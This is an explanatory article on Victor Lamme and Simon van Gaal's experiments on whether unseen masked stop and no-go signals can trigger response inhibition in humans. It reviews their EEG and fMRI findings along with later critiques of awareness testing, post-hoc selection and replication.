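# Victor Lamme and Simon van Gaal on unconscious high-level processing

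## What does it mean to respond to something one has not seen?

Victor Lamme and Simon van Gaal are cognitive neuroscientists whose joint work at the University of Amsterdam concerns how much the brain does with things a person does not see. Lamme had a theory of what makes vision conscious before the two began to publish together. Their experiments bore on this theory because they suggested that unseen signals can reach the brain mechanisms that hold back an action. Van Gaal collected the early experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Brain mechanisms of unconscious cognitive control* (2009), which Lamme and the psychologist K. Richard Ridderinkhof supervised. In a 2012 review, Lamme and van Gaal concluded more broadly that a sophisticated ability does not show that the process behind it is conscious.

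Researchers had found responses to unseen stimuli before Lamme and van Gaal's work. In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost tested four people who had lost part of their sight through damage to the visual cortex. The patients said they saw nothing in the blind region, but they did better than chance when asked to move their eyes towards a light there. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, describe this case of "blindsight" alongside milder effects in healthy people. In one of their own experiments, volunteers judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five, just after another number had flashed by too quickly to see. The volunteers answered faster the closer the hidden number was to the visible one. Brain recordings showed that they had also begun to prepare a hand response to the hidden number.

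### Masking

To produce such effects in people with intact sight, an experimenter must let a stimulus reach the brain but keep it out of awareness. Masking does this by showing another stimulus just before or after the hidden one.

In the variety called metacontrast, a small disc appears briefly, followed by a ring whose inner edge fits closely around the place where the disc was. With the right timing, people see the ring but not the disc. Visibility depends on the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time from the start of one stimulus to the start of the next. According to Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, visibility typically follows a U-shaped curve: the disc is easy to see when the two start almost together, hardest to see at an SOA of about 50 milliseconds (ms), and easy to see again at longer SOAs. Other displays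 mask most strongly at the shortest SOAs, and *Metacontrast masking does not change with different display technologies* notes that a shift of only 10 to 20 ms can alter visibility considerably. Metacontrast is convenient for research because the same disc and ring can be used in a seen and an unseen condition, with only the SOA changed.

The disc and the ring never overlap, so they stimulate different cells in the retina, and the interference between them must arise mostly in the cortex. The interference occurs even when the disc is shown to one eye and the ring to the other.

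A ring does not fit around a word, so words have to be masked differently. In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior* (2011), van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues studied stopping by hiding the word STOP among strings of random consonants. Participants first saw an arrow telling them which button to press. After a variable delay, they saw two consonant strings for 43 ms each, then STOP for 29 ms, then two more strings for 43 ms each. The whole series took about a fifth of a second. To make the word visible, the experimenters replaced the last two strings with a blank screen. STOP therefore stayed on the screen equally long in both conditions, and only what came after it differed. On other trials, a neutral Dutch word of similar frequency replaced STOP, so any difference in behaviour had to come from which word was shown.

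"Masked" describes only how a stimulus was shown, so researchers need a separate test to establish that it was unseen, meaning that the person had no awareness of it.

### Testing awareness

A subjective measure of awareness relies on what people say about their own experience, such as a yes or no answer to whether a word was there. The method goes back to 1884, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger and rate how sure they felt. People who professed to notice no difference still chose correctly more often than chance. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Charles Eriksen later rejected this kind of evidence. A "no" may mean that the person saw nothing, or that they glimpsed something but did not think it worth a "yes".

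An objective measure tries to get around this caution. In a forced-choice task the participant has to pick one of two answers on every trial, guessing if necessary, and the experimenter looks only at whether the answers beat chance. Researchers usually express the result as sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a report of a signal that was present, and a false alarm is a report of one that was absent. Sensitivity, or d′, is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% about −0.5. An invented participant with 69% hits and 31% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1. A more cautious participant, with 31% hits and 7% false alarms, misses most of the signals and gets fewer answers right overall,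 yet also has a d′ of about 1, since z(7%) is about −1.5. This participant is less willing to say yes but tells signal from no signal equally well. Someone with equal rates of hits and false alarms, whether 50% or 5%, has a d′ of zero.

Subjective and objective tests of awareness can disagree, and in the 2011 stopping study they disagreed slightly. Van Gaal and colleagues first asked participants after each trial whether STOP had appeared. Participants detected 99.6% of the visible stop signals and none of the masked ones. The experimenters then told them that every masked trial contained a word, that half of the words would be STOP, and that they had to choose which word had appeared. Over 192 such trials, fifteen of the nineteen participants scored at chance, averaging 52.4% correct, and four did better. The experimenters excluded those four because they could not be certain that the four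 had been unaware of the masked words during the main task.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to regard people like those four. Some hold that any d′ above zero means the person was conscious of the stimulus, whatever they say. Others hold that a d′ above zero together with a sincere denial is what unconscious perception should look like, because a guess can draw on information that never entered awareness. Dehaene and Naccache lean towards the second view. They argue that a d′ of zero suggests no information was available to consciousness, but a positive d′ may mix conscious and unconscious influences, so reports remain the crucial evidence. Sceptics cited by Jimenez and colleagues would treat all perception as conscious until someone proves otherwise. More trials of the same kind would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what d′ measures.

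A score at chance does not establish that d′ is zero, because a test, particularly a short one, can fail to detect a small difference from zero.

*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), written by 32 researchers including van Gaal, uses a working definition in which a person processes some content unconsciously if it has a measurable effect and the person could not report having perceived it, even when asked. The content may be a single feature, so somebody can notice a flicker without being aware of which word caused it.

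### Why control seemed to need consciousness

By the 1990s most researchers accepted that unseen stimuli could speed up or slow down simple responses, but cognitive control seemed different. In *Consciousness and cognitive control*, Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012) describe it as the processes that prepare the mind to handle stimuli in a particular way and adjust it when they need to be handled differently. Examples include switching between tasks and correcting one's errors. They note that older textbooks discussed such processes under "will".

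Several psychologists tied control to consciousness, among them Carlo Umiltà in 1988 and Anthony Jack and Tim Shallice in 2001. Dehaene and Naccache made the most explicit case. In their account, whether a task needs consciousness depends on whether the brain already has a pathway for it, laid down by evolution, development or practice, and not on how difficult the computation is. Recognising a face is enormously complex but can proceed without consciousness, whereas taking 8 from 21 is trivial but requires conscious effort. Where the brain has no such pathway, separate processes must exchange information through what they call a global workspace, a network of neurons with long-distance connections, especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. Information in the workspace becomes available to many processes at once, and on this theory, being conscious of the information consists in that availability.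 They tentatively proposed that planning a new strategy, controlling its execution and correcting its errors all depend on the workspace.

Their evidence included an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz. People were shown the word RED or GREEN and just afterwards named the colour of a red or green string. Normally a mismatched word slows the answer. When 75% of the pairs were mismatched, people learned to expect the opposite colour and became faster on the mismatches, but only if they could see the word. When the word was masked, mismatches still slowed them. Kunde and colleagues point out that in a later version of the experiment the visible words also stayed on longer, which changed the timing and made the comparison imperfect. But another study that held the timing constant also found that people did not use the unseen words.

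Inhibitory control, which means withholding or cancelling a prepared action, was a hard test of this view. A hidden number can speed up a button press that the person is about to make anyway, but a stop signal has to counteract the press on the same trial in which the signal appears. Dehaene and Naccache had written that an unconscious stimulus should be unable to change processing from trial to trial through top-down control, so an effective unseen stop signal would contradict them rather directly. Stopping also relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, which many researchers consider pivotal for awareness, as van Gaal, de Lange and Cohen (2012) observe in *The role of consciousness in cognitive control and decision making*.

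Eimer and Schlaghecken had already reported one kind of unconscious inhibition in 1998. They found that a masked arrow first favours the response it points to and then, if more than about 100 ms pass before the target appears, suppresses it. But nobody had told their participants to treat the arrow as a reason to hold back, and the suppression looks like an automatic rebound. A stop signal, by contrast, inhibits a response only because participants have been told to stop when it appears. Even so, stopping in response to an unseen signal could also have become automatic. Dehaene and Naccache allow that practice can do this to a once effortful operation, and someone who has obeyed hundreds of visible stop signals has had a lot of practice.

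### The sweep and the return

Lamme's theory starts from the timing of vision. A signal from the eye takes roughly 55 to 70 ms to reach the primary visual cortex, then about 10 ms to reach each successive area. Within 100 to 150 ms of the image's appearance, this feedforward sweep has spread through the whole brain and begun to prepare possible movements. Cells along the way already respond selectively to colour, motion or faces. From around 100 ms, though some exchange may start sooner, higher areas send signals back to lower ones and areas signal each other repeatedly, which is called recurrent processing. Lamme argued in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that the sweep is unconscious even when it reaches the frontal lobes, so a cell tuned to faces can fire without the person seeing a face. He argued that visual experience arises when areas engage in recurrent processing.

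Much of the support comes from masking experiments. In recordings from single cells in monkeys, a metacontrast mask leaves the early response of the primary visual cortex largely intact but weakens the activity after 100 ms. Tapia and Beck describe a similar result in people, from an experiment using EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. When participants saw a textured figure, the recordings showed an early response in the first 110 ms and two later waves that the experimenters attributed to recurrent signals. When a mask hid the figure, only the early response remained. An older explanation, which *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* (2023) rejects, is that the fast response to the onset of the mask suppresses the slower response to the target, without any recurrent signals. If masks do cut off recurrent processing, that suggests that experience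 needs it, but not that recurrent processing is enough. Tapia and Beck mention cases in which the brain goes on combining features for hundreds of milliseconds, presumably through recurrent processing, while the stimuli never reach awareness.

Whether recurrent processing is enough for consciousness depends partly on what one means by "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, such as the look of red or the feel of a pain. Access consciousness is being able to use the content of an experience to reason, act or report. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people can experience more than they can access. People who glimpse a grid of letters can name only a few of them, but Block thinks they experience them all. Dehaene and colleagues reply that this richness is an illusion, and that people wrongly suppose they were conscious of every letter because they can attend to any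 one they like.

Lamme sides with Block and locates the distinction in the brain. He holds that recurrent processing within the visual areas produces phenomenal experience, and that people can report the experience when this processing extends to frontal and parietal areas. He cites an experiment in which people watched a stream of letters while textured squares appeared in the background. Half of them said afterwards that they had seen no squares, although their brain signals showed recurrent processing in visual areas. Lamme thinks they may well have seen the squares and forgotten them. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* raises the difficulty that only the recurrent processing itself indicates that any experience took place, so it is unclear how one could test the claim. Lamme answers that neural evidence should count as much as what people say and may sometimes overrule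 it, which anyone who takes reports as the final authority will find hard to accept.

Deeply masked stimuli are largely outside this dispute. Lamme accepts that they are not experienced, because on his account the mask removes recurrent processing as well as report. Workspace theorists agree, but because the information never became widely available. If a stop signal masked this way still inhibits a response, both sides must count that as control without consciousness.

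## Can an unseen signal make people hold back a response?

Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues published their first test of this in 2008. They used a go/no-go task in which fifteen psychology students pressed a button as fast as they could whenever a black ring appeared, unless they saw a small grey circle just before it. The circle lasted 16.7 ms and fitted exactly inside the ring, so the ring also served as a metacontrast mask. The students could see the circle when the ring appeared 83 ms after the circle's onset, but not when the ring followed immediately, 16.7 ms after onset.

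Each student completed 4,200 trials over three days. The ring appeared alone on 70% of the trials, after a visible circle on 15%, and after a masked circle on 15%. Nobody told the students about the masked circles.

The task was difficult even when the circle was visible, and the students withheld only about 60 to 75% of their responses to it. After a masked circle they usually pressed. They also held back occasionally when the ring appeared alone, because they wrongly thought they had seen a circle. The experimenters therefore compared how often students withheld responses after a masked circle and after no circle. Students withheld slightly more often after a masked circle (p = 0.043; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred).

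### A missing speed-up

The response times are harder to interpret because a masked stimulus tends to speed up the response to whatever follows it. If the circle's presence made people 10 ms faster and its meaning made them 10 ms slower, the two would cancel out, and the circle would seem to have had no effect.

To measure how much the circle sped people up when it had no meaning, the experimenters showed another fifteen students the same rings and grey circles but made a black cross the signal to hold back. These students responded faster after a masked circle than without one (p < 0.001), while in the main group the masked circle made no reliable difference (p = 0.167). The circle's effect differed reliably between the groups (p = 0.006), and the experimenters concluded that it had slowed the students for whom it meant "stop".

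So the "slowing" in this experiment means that the experimental group did not show the speed-up seen in the control group. Both groups were small, and the control group was also slightly faster overall.

After the last session, the main group took two tests of awareness. In a yes/no test they reported 93.3% of the visible circles but only 2.0% of the masked ones, and they also reported a circle on 0.8% of the trials that had none. In a forced-choice test of 200 trials, the experimenters told them that half the trials contained a masked circle. The students answered "yes" on 44.9% of the trials with a circle and on 43.1% of those without. Their sensitivity was therefore:

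d′ = z(0.449) − z(0.431) ≈ −0.13 − (−0.17) ≈ 0.05

This agrees with the experimenters' reported average, which did not differ reliably from zero (p = 0.29). Students with higher d′ tended to withhold fewer responses after masked circles (rho = −0.52, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1). If occasional glimpses had caused the effect, those students should have withheld more.

### What the EEG recordings added

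The experimenters recorded EEG in the third session. About 150 ms after the ring appeared, activity at the back of the head differed in both groups between trials with and without a masked circle, so the visual cortex evidently registered the circle whether or not it mattered to the task. Between 309 and 418 ms, activity over the front of the head also differed, but only in the group for whom the circle meant "stop". *The role of consciousness in cognitive control and decision making* takes this as a sign that unseen stimuli irrelevant to the task probably fade quickly as they pass to higher areas.

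In the main group, students with a larger frontal difference also slowed more after masked circles (rho = 0.53, p = 0.043). Because the group had only fifteen people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 0.8. Source modeling suggested that the scalp signals came from the prefrontal cortex, mainly on the right side, although EEG can locate activity only roughly.

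The frontal difference was also in an unexpected direction. It fell in the time range of the P3, a positive wave that peaks roughly 300 to 500 ms after a signal. A signal to hold back normally produces a larger P3 than a signal to go, and the visible circles did so here, but the masked circles produced a smaller one. Van Gaal and colleagues argued that this ruled out accidental glimpses, because a glimpsed circle should produce a weaker version of the visible effect, not the opposite effect. But if a larger P3 indicates inhibition, a smaller one makes it harder to argue that the masked circle set off the same inhibitory process.

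### Cancelling a response already under way

In a stop-signal task, the signal to stop comes after the signal to act, so people have to cancel a response they have already begun. Van Gaal and colleagues reported two such experiments in 2009. Masked stop signals occasionally stopped a response altogether, and they slowed the others. The slowing was greater in people who were quick to stop when they could see the signal.

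The 2011 study added EEG to the task described earlier, with its arrows and hidden word STOP, and analysed the fifteen participants who had scored at chance in the forced-choice test. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers estimate how long stopping takes by treating it as a race between two processes. One starts with the arrow and leads to a button press, the other starts with STOP and works to cancel the press, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does. A computer program lengthened the delay before STOP by 14.3 ms after each successful stop to a visible signal and shortened it by the same amount after each failure, which kept the success rate near one half.

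In this experiment people failed to stop on about 46% of the trials with a visible STOP. On the race account, these were the trials on which the press would have been among the fastest 46%, so the stopping process must have finished at about the 46th percentile of ordinary response times. This point of no return came about 500 ms after the arrow, and only slower presses should be open to cancellation. Subtracting the average delay before STOP from this time gives a stopping time of a little over 300 ms.

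If masked signals set off the same process, they too should mainly affect slow presses. In the second session, they delayed the faster half of responses by about 4 ms and the slower half by about 26 ms, with average response times of about 520 ms. This fits the race account, but differences between conditions often grow among slow responses for other reasons too. The original race model also allows only for a press or a cancellation, so van Gaal and colleagues explained the delayed presses using a later version in which the two processes interfere with each other near the end.

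Masked signals did not reliably make people stop (p = 0.16). Each participant received 240 masked STOP signals in the second session, or 3,600 across the group. The reported percentages imply that participants withheld a response to about five of these, and to about two of the 3,600 masked neutral words. Practice increased the slowing from the first session to the second, while complete stops almost disappeared.

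The table compares visible and masked signals in the second session. The N2 is a negative wave that usually peaks 200 to 300 ms after a stop signal. Each N2 or P3 figure is the largest difference, in microvolts (µV), between trials with STOP and trials with a neutral word.

| | Visible STOP | Masked STOP |
|---|---|---|
| Responses withheld | 54.5% | 0.14% |
| N2 difference, front and centre of the head | 2.7 µV | 2.3 µV |
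| P3 difference | 8.9 µV | 1.0 µV |
| Period in which the P3 differed | 375–656 ms | 512–570 ms |
| Slowing on the next trial after a failure to stop | 15 ms | 0.5 ms |

The N2 is the best evidence that visible and masked signals engage a common process. People with a larger N2 after visible signals stopped faster, and people with a larger N2 after masked signals slowed down more (rho = −0.63, negative because the N2 is a negative wave). The P3 did not correlate with performance in either condition. Masked signals made the P3 slightly larger, as visible signals did, whereas in 2008 they had the opposite effect. Van Gaal and colleagues had used that reversal to argue that nobody had glimpsed the signals, and they could not make that argument here.

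Part of the difference in the P3 between visible and masked signals may reflect whether people pressed the button, rather than whether they were aware of the signal. The experimenters analysed trials on which people managed to stop when the signal was visible, but had to use trials on which people pressed the button when it was masked, because people almost always pressed it.

The last row of the table concerns another kind of control, the caution people often show after an error. Participants slowed down after they failed to obey a visible STOP, but not after they failed to obey a masked one. Van Gaal and colleagues count this as further evidence that the masked signals were unseen. It also means a masked signal could delay the current response without leading people to adjust the next one.

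### Locating the activity

To find out which frontal areas an unseen signal reaches, van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Their study, *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010), used an improved version of the go/no-go task. *Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes* explains that the ring now followed either a no-go stimulus or a go stimulus, and that the experimenters could mask both. Any speed-up from having a stimulus before the ring should apply to both, so the experimenters could measure slowing within each person, without a separate control group.

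Visible no-go signals activated a broad network of frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the right. Masked signals activated smaller patches, mainly in the inferior frontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, and the pre-supplementary motor area, on the lobe's inner surface. The pre-supplementary motor area helps to select and hold back actions. People with more activation across these areas slowed down more, which suggests that the activity was related to behaviour but does not prove that it caused the slowing.

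The 2010 study calls the slowing "substantial", but in such tasks it can amount to a few milliseconds. For example, *The Divergent Effects of Fear and Disgust on Inhibitory Control* used strongly masked go and no-go stimuli with 18 people and found average response times of 475 ms after a no-go stimulus and 466 ms after a go stimulus, a difference of about 2%.

### When the signal keeps changing its meaning

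In these experiments the signal always meant the same thing, so holding back could have become automatic with practice. Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) tried to prevent this in *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*.

At the start of each trial, a visible cue showed whether a square or a diamond would mean "hold back". A masked square or diamond then appeared for 16.7 ms, followed by a visible square or diamond as the target. The same masked shape could therefore mean "go" on one trial and "hold back" on the next. Three of the 27 participants later identified the masked shapes at above-chance rates, so the analysis covered the other 24.

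When the visible target was a no-go signal, a masked no-go shape raised the rate of holding back by 10.8% compared with a masked go shape. When the target was a go signal, the masked no-go shape slowed responses by about 8 ms, against an average response time of 337 ms. But it did not make people miss more responses, as they pressed correctly on 98.6% of these trials after a masked no-go shape and on 98.4% after a masked go shape. The unseen shape thus helped people hold back when the visible target was also a no-go signal, but did not stop them by itself.

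Wokke and colleagues also checked whether the effects arose because people had learned the shape's meaning on the previous trial. The effects were no larger when the no-go shape had stayed the same than when it had just changed, which counts against this explanation.

A simpler explanation of the behaviour, though, is that a masked shape just makes the target easier to recognise when the two match. A masked no-go shape always matches a no-go target and never a go target. If so, a matching shape should make people hold back more accurately on no-go targets and respond faster to go targets, and both happened. Wokke and colleagues reject this explanation because the no-go shape favoured inhibition whether or not it matched the target. But the experiment had no neutral masked shape, so it couldn't distinguish a delay caused by a mismatch from a speed-up caused by a match.

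Their EEG results are more persuasive on this point, because the analysis combined go and no-go targets to try to cancel the effect of matching. Masked no-go shapes still produced a larger N2 and P3 than masked go shapes. The N2 difference was 0.43 µV, compared with 0.70 µV for visible targets, and the P3 difference was 0.28 µV, compared with 2.33 µV. If the matching effects did cancel, people can process an unseen shape according to a rule they were given only a second or so earlier, though the cue that gave the rule was always visible.

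### Other kinds of control

Van Gaal and Lamme's 2012 review, *Unconscious high-level information processing*, lists response inhibition, task switching, conflict monitoring and error detection as functions that unseen stimuli can influence.

The best-known experiment on task switching is by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham (2007). *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* describes how people saw a word and judged either its sound or its meaning, for example whether it had two syllables or whether it was concrete. A visible square or diamond just before the word indicated which judgement to make. A smaller, masked square or diamond appeared before the visible one and could indicate either task. When it indicated the wrong task, people responded more slowly and made more errors. Brain scans showed more activity in areas that served the wrong task and less in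 areas that served the right one. Lau and Passingham scanned twelve people and discarded the data of two, who had identified the masked shapes better in the condition meant to hide them.

The interference appeared only when the masked shape was hard to see. This is weaker evidence that awareness was unnecessary than it first appears, because in this display the shape was harder to see at an SOA of 83 ms than at 16 ms, so the less visible shape also had more time to act before the real instruction arrived. The extra time might explain the stronger effect. In a commentary published the same year, *What You Set Is Not What You See*, Leonard and Chiu noted that there was no neutral shape for comparison. Extra activity in the prefrontal cortex could therefore reflect a clash between two instructions or the effort of preparing two tasks. They also suggested that the unseen shapes may have had an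 effect only because people were already looking for squares and diamonds.

The evidence on conflict is mixed. People usually cope better with conflicting signals if the previous trial also involved a conflict. In *Unconsciously triggered conflict adaptation*, van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010) found this adjustment even when masking hid the stimulus that caused the earlier conflict. Heinemann and colleagues (2009) got a different result in an experiment where the colour of a background rectangle indicated how often conflict would occur. Visible conflicting numbers slowed people by 54 ms when the colour meant that conflict was rare, but by only 32 ms when it meant that conflict was common. This difference disappeared when masking made the numbers hard to see. Brain scans also suggest that unseen conflict activates less of the brain. In *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and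 Unconscious Conflict Control*, a visible mismatch between a word and a colour activated a wide frontal and parietal network. A masked mismatch activated only part of that network, in the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain.

Van Gaal's thesis reports that "unconscious errors" increased the synchrony of brain rhythms between prefrontal and occipital areas. Pressing the button despite an unseen stop signal is one such error, and in the 2011 experiment it had no reliable effect on how fast people responded next.

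## How well has the evidence held up?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Does response inhibition occur unconsciously?*, pooled 34 masked go/no-go studies with 521 participants. After excluding studies in which people consciously experienced the no-go signal, they found that masked no-go signals slowed responses by an average of 8.47 ms. The exclusion matters because people who see the signal even occasionally can hold back on purpose. If they glimpsed it on 3% of trials and hesitated for 300 ms each time, the average delay would be 9 ms without any unconscious inhibition.

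The Bayes factor (BF10) was 2.71, meaning the data were 2.71 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. Researchers usually call values between 1/3 and 3 inconclusive. Someone who was 50% confident in the effect beforehand should now be about 73% confident. Huang and colleagues do not rule out unconscious inhibition, but they find no solid evidence for it and call for more rigorous methods.

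### Passing as unaware

The meta-analysis concerns go/no-go tasks, so the stop-signal evidence has to be assessed separately. In the 2011 study with the hidden word STOP, van Gaal and colleagues dropped four of nineteen participants for scoring above chance in the forced-choice test. This is post-hoc selection, which means dropping participants or trials afterwards because an awareness test suggests that the stimulus was seen. Test scores depend on luck as well as ability, so this seemingly sensible precaution may miss some participants who saw the word.

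The test had 192 trials, and at the usual 5% significance level a participant needed 111 correct answers (57.8%) to count as above chance. Someone whose true accuracy was 55% would average 105.6 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(192 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 6.9. They would get 110 or fewer, and so be classed as at chance, about 76% of the time. Someone with a true accuracy of 60% would be classed as at chance about a quarter of the time.

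On average, people with low scores have had more bad luck than good, so their scores would tend to move back towards the group average if they took the test again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, simulated 200 participants with an average priming effect of about 100 ms and average awareness somewhat above zero. Those who scored zero or below on awareness still had an average priming effect of 64 ms. An experimenter who analysed only these participants would report unconscious priming, although many of them had scored below their true level of awareness.

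The fifteen people who remained in the stop-signal study averaged 52.4% correct, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. None of them beat chance individually, but the published figures are enough for a new calculation that tests them as a group:

t = (52.4 − 50) / (2.6 / √15) ≈ 3.6, with 14 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.003

As a group, the "unaware" participants could tell STOP from the neutral word slightly better than chance. Their true accuracy plausibly lay between 51.0% and 53.8%. Dropping the top scorers narrows the spread of the scores, which could exaggerate this result, but treating the group's 2,880 answers as a single sample still gives a p-value of about 0.01.

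Shanks describes the same pattern in research on implicit learning. A meta-analysis combined 67 experiments whose awareness tests were all non-significant. The pooled results showed a small but reliable degree of awareness, which the average test had only about a 20% chance of detecting.

Van Gaal and colleagues checked whether visibility could explain their results, and they advised caution in calling any stimulus unconscious. People with higher test scores did not slow down reliably more (rho = 0.20, p = 0.49), and their scores did not predict the EEG differences. But with only fifteen people, the true correlation with slowing could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.65. Clear glimpses cannot as easily explain why people did not slow down after errors on masked trials, though a very faint impression might also be too weak to make them notice an error.

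An accuracy of 52% or 53% does not prove that anyone consciously saw the word. Researchers who trust participants who sincerely deny seeing it can still call the effect unconscious, but they can't support that conclusion by saying the group performed at chance.

### The dispute over selection

One of Shanks's examples of the problem was a 2012 study by Sklar and colleagues, who reported that people could solve simple sums unconsciously. They had excluded more than half of their participants for seeing the sums. In 2021 Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin replied that Shanks had exaggerated the problem. They argued that regression to the mean matters little when the awareness test is reliable and its scores are unrelated to the size of the effect. They also warned that correcting for it could lead researchers to reject real unconscious effects.

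Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, answered that this misplaces the error. Selection does not inflate the measured effect. It makes the selected people look less aware than they are, whether or not awareness and the effect are correlated. How much less depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

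true subgroup mean = group mean − reliability × (group mean − measured subgroup mean)

The subgroup's score needs no correction if the test is perfectly reliable, but if the test has zero reliability, the subgroup's true mean is the same as the whole group's. Rothkirch and colleagues agree with Sklar and colleagues that the bias is negligible when the test is reliable. But the reliabilities they collected, largely from their own research, were often below 0.5 and approached zero under strong masking.

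A reliability near zero is not itself a sign of awareness, because if nobody can see the stimulus, all the differences between people's scores are noise. But then there is no reason to drop the high scorers, and the experimenter should test whether the whole group is at chance.

In the stop-signal study, the four excluded people must each have scored at least 57.8%, so all nineteen participants averaged at least 53.5%. With that minimum average and a reliability of 0.5, the formula gives a true accuracy of about 53% for the remaining fifteen, compared with their observed 52.4%. Selection therefore probably changed the estimate only slightly, and the group was above chance even before the correction. Rothkirch and colleagues also found above-chance accuracy in one of the arithmetic experiments, where the supposedly unaware participants averaged 52%, with a plausible range of 51% to 54%.

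### Comparing the effect with awareness

Van Gaal has since become one of the critics. In *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming*, Stein, van Gaal and Fahrenfort (2024) studied semantic priming, in which a word affects the response to a later word with a related meaning. They varied how long the first word appeared and compared ways of analysing the data. Post-hoc selection, low statistical power and conventional significance tests could lead to false claims of unconscious priming. Larger samples, Bayesian tests and a direct comparison between priming and awareness could prevent such claims. They conclude that many past experiments, "including our own", fall short of these standards, which casts doubt on earlier claims about unconscious processing.

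The effect and the awareness score need to be compared directly, because one can be significant and the other non-significant without a reliable difference between them. In the stop-signal study, the masked word delayed responses by about 15 ms on average. Suppose that a person's response times varied with a standard deviation of 100 ms (an invented but realistic figure). Someone guessing from a single response time whether the hidden word was STOP would be right only about 53% of the time, which is about as well as the participants did when they guessed. Averaging over thousands of trials can reveal a delay that carries almost no information on any one trial, so the slowing alone does not show that the brain used information the person lacked.

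Huang and colleagues made this comparison for the go/no-go studies. Sensitivity to the masked signals was only 0.09 higher in the inhibition task than in the awareness test, and the BF10 of 2.39 is again inconclusive.

### The threshold for saying "seen"

Asking people what they saw raises another problem, because they have to decide how strong an impression must be before they call it "seen". Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), including van Gaal, showed in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* that this threshold also affects what brain recordings seem to show. In two EEG experiments, people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and looked for a square that appeared for 40 ms in one experiment and 30 ms in the other. The experimenters sometimes deducted money for missed squares and sometimes for false alarms. This changed people's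 thresholds considerably but their sensitivity only slightly. In the first experiment, sensitivity (d′) was 2.12 when misses cost money and 2.39 when false alarms did.

The experimenters then trained a computer program to tell from the EEG whether a square had appeared. In the first experiment, the program did better on "unseen" trials when people had been cautious about reporting a square. A cautious person labels fairly strong signals "unseen", which raises the average strength of the "unseen" signals. The brain then seems to process more information unconsciously, although only the labelling has changed.

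In the second experiment, people rated their experience on a four-point scale, and the threshold mainly affected the trials they rated as seen. Their ratings shifted even though they were told to go only by their experience.

This problem affects the Amsterdam inhibition experiments less, because they compared masked with visible signals and did not sort trials by what people reported. But their yes/no awareness tests do depend on the threshold for saying "yes". The test in the stop-signal study mixed masked words with clearly visible ones, so someone with a faint impression of a masked word might reasonably answer "no" because the visible words were so much clearer.

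### The wider record

Attempts to replicate other high-level unconscious effects have often failed. One possible defence is that the effects are real but differ between people. If a hidden stimulus speeds up half the participants by 15 ms and slows the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero even though the stimulus affected everyone.

Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, looked for effects hidden by differences between people in 26 null results from eight studies with 470 people. Two of their tests were new. One repeatedly split each person's trials into two random halves and checked whether the effect went in the same direction in both. The other measured the size of each person's effect and ignored its direction. Each new test found hidden effects in 2 of the 26 cases, while three existing methods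 found none. In 136 null results from other areas of psychology, the new tests found hidden effects in 62% and 69% of cases.

The tests can miss small effects in studies of the usual size, but Yaron and colleagues calculated that they should have found more effects if even an eighth of the datasets had contained one. Their work can't show how common unconscious effects are in general, because they deliberately chose null results, but it makes this defence of the failed experiments unlikely.

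The evidence has held up better for working memory, the ability to hold information briefly in mind for use. In 2011 Soto and colleagues reported that people could remember a striped patch they said they had not seen, well enough to judge its orientation two seconds later. Franco-Martínez, Rey-Sáez and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with 531 people, who each completed 720 trials. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

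When people said they had not seen the patch, they still answered correctly 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. This figure relies on trials selected by people's own reports, and people who were better at detecting the patch also did better on the memory task (r = 0.228). Franco-Martínez and colleagues therefore also used data from all the participants to estimate how well someone with no ability to detect the patch would do, and the estimate was above chance. Errors in measuring detection could inflate such an estimate, but the researchers present evidence that their measures were highly reliable. They conclude that working memory can operate on unconscious information. However, the Replication Atlas, run by the research network FORRT, lists the outcome for the original study, *Working memory without consciousness*, as "mixed".

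### Can researchers agree on a better test?

Soto and Shanks joined van Gaal in writing the 2025 recommendations on studying unconscious processing. According to Stockart and colleagues, the group held three meetings and adopted only recommendations that at least two-thirds of its members supported. The group agreed on ten and left nine issues open. It recommends, for example, that experimenters use precise measures, combine reports with forced-choice tests on every trial, and check how often measurement error could have led them to misclassify people or trials.

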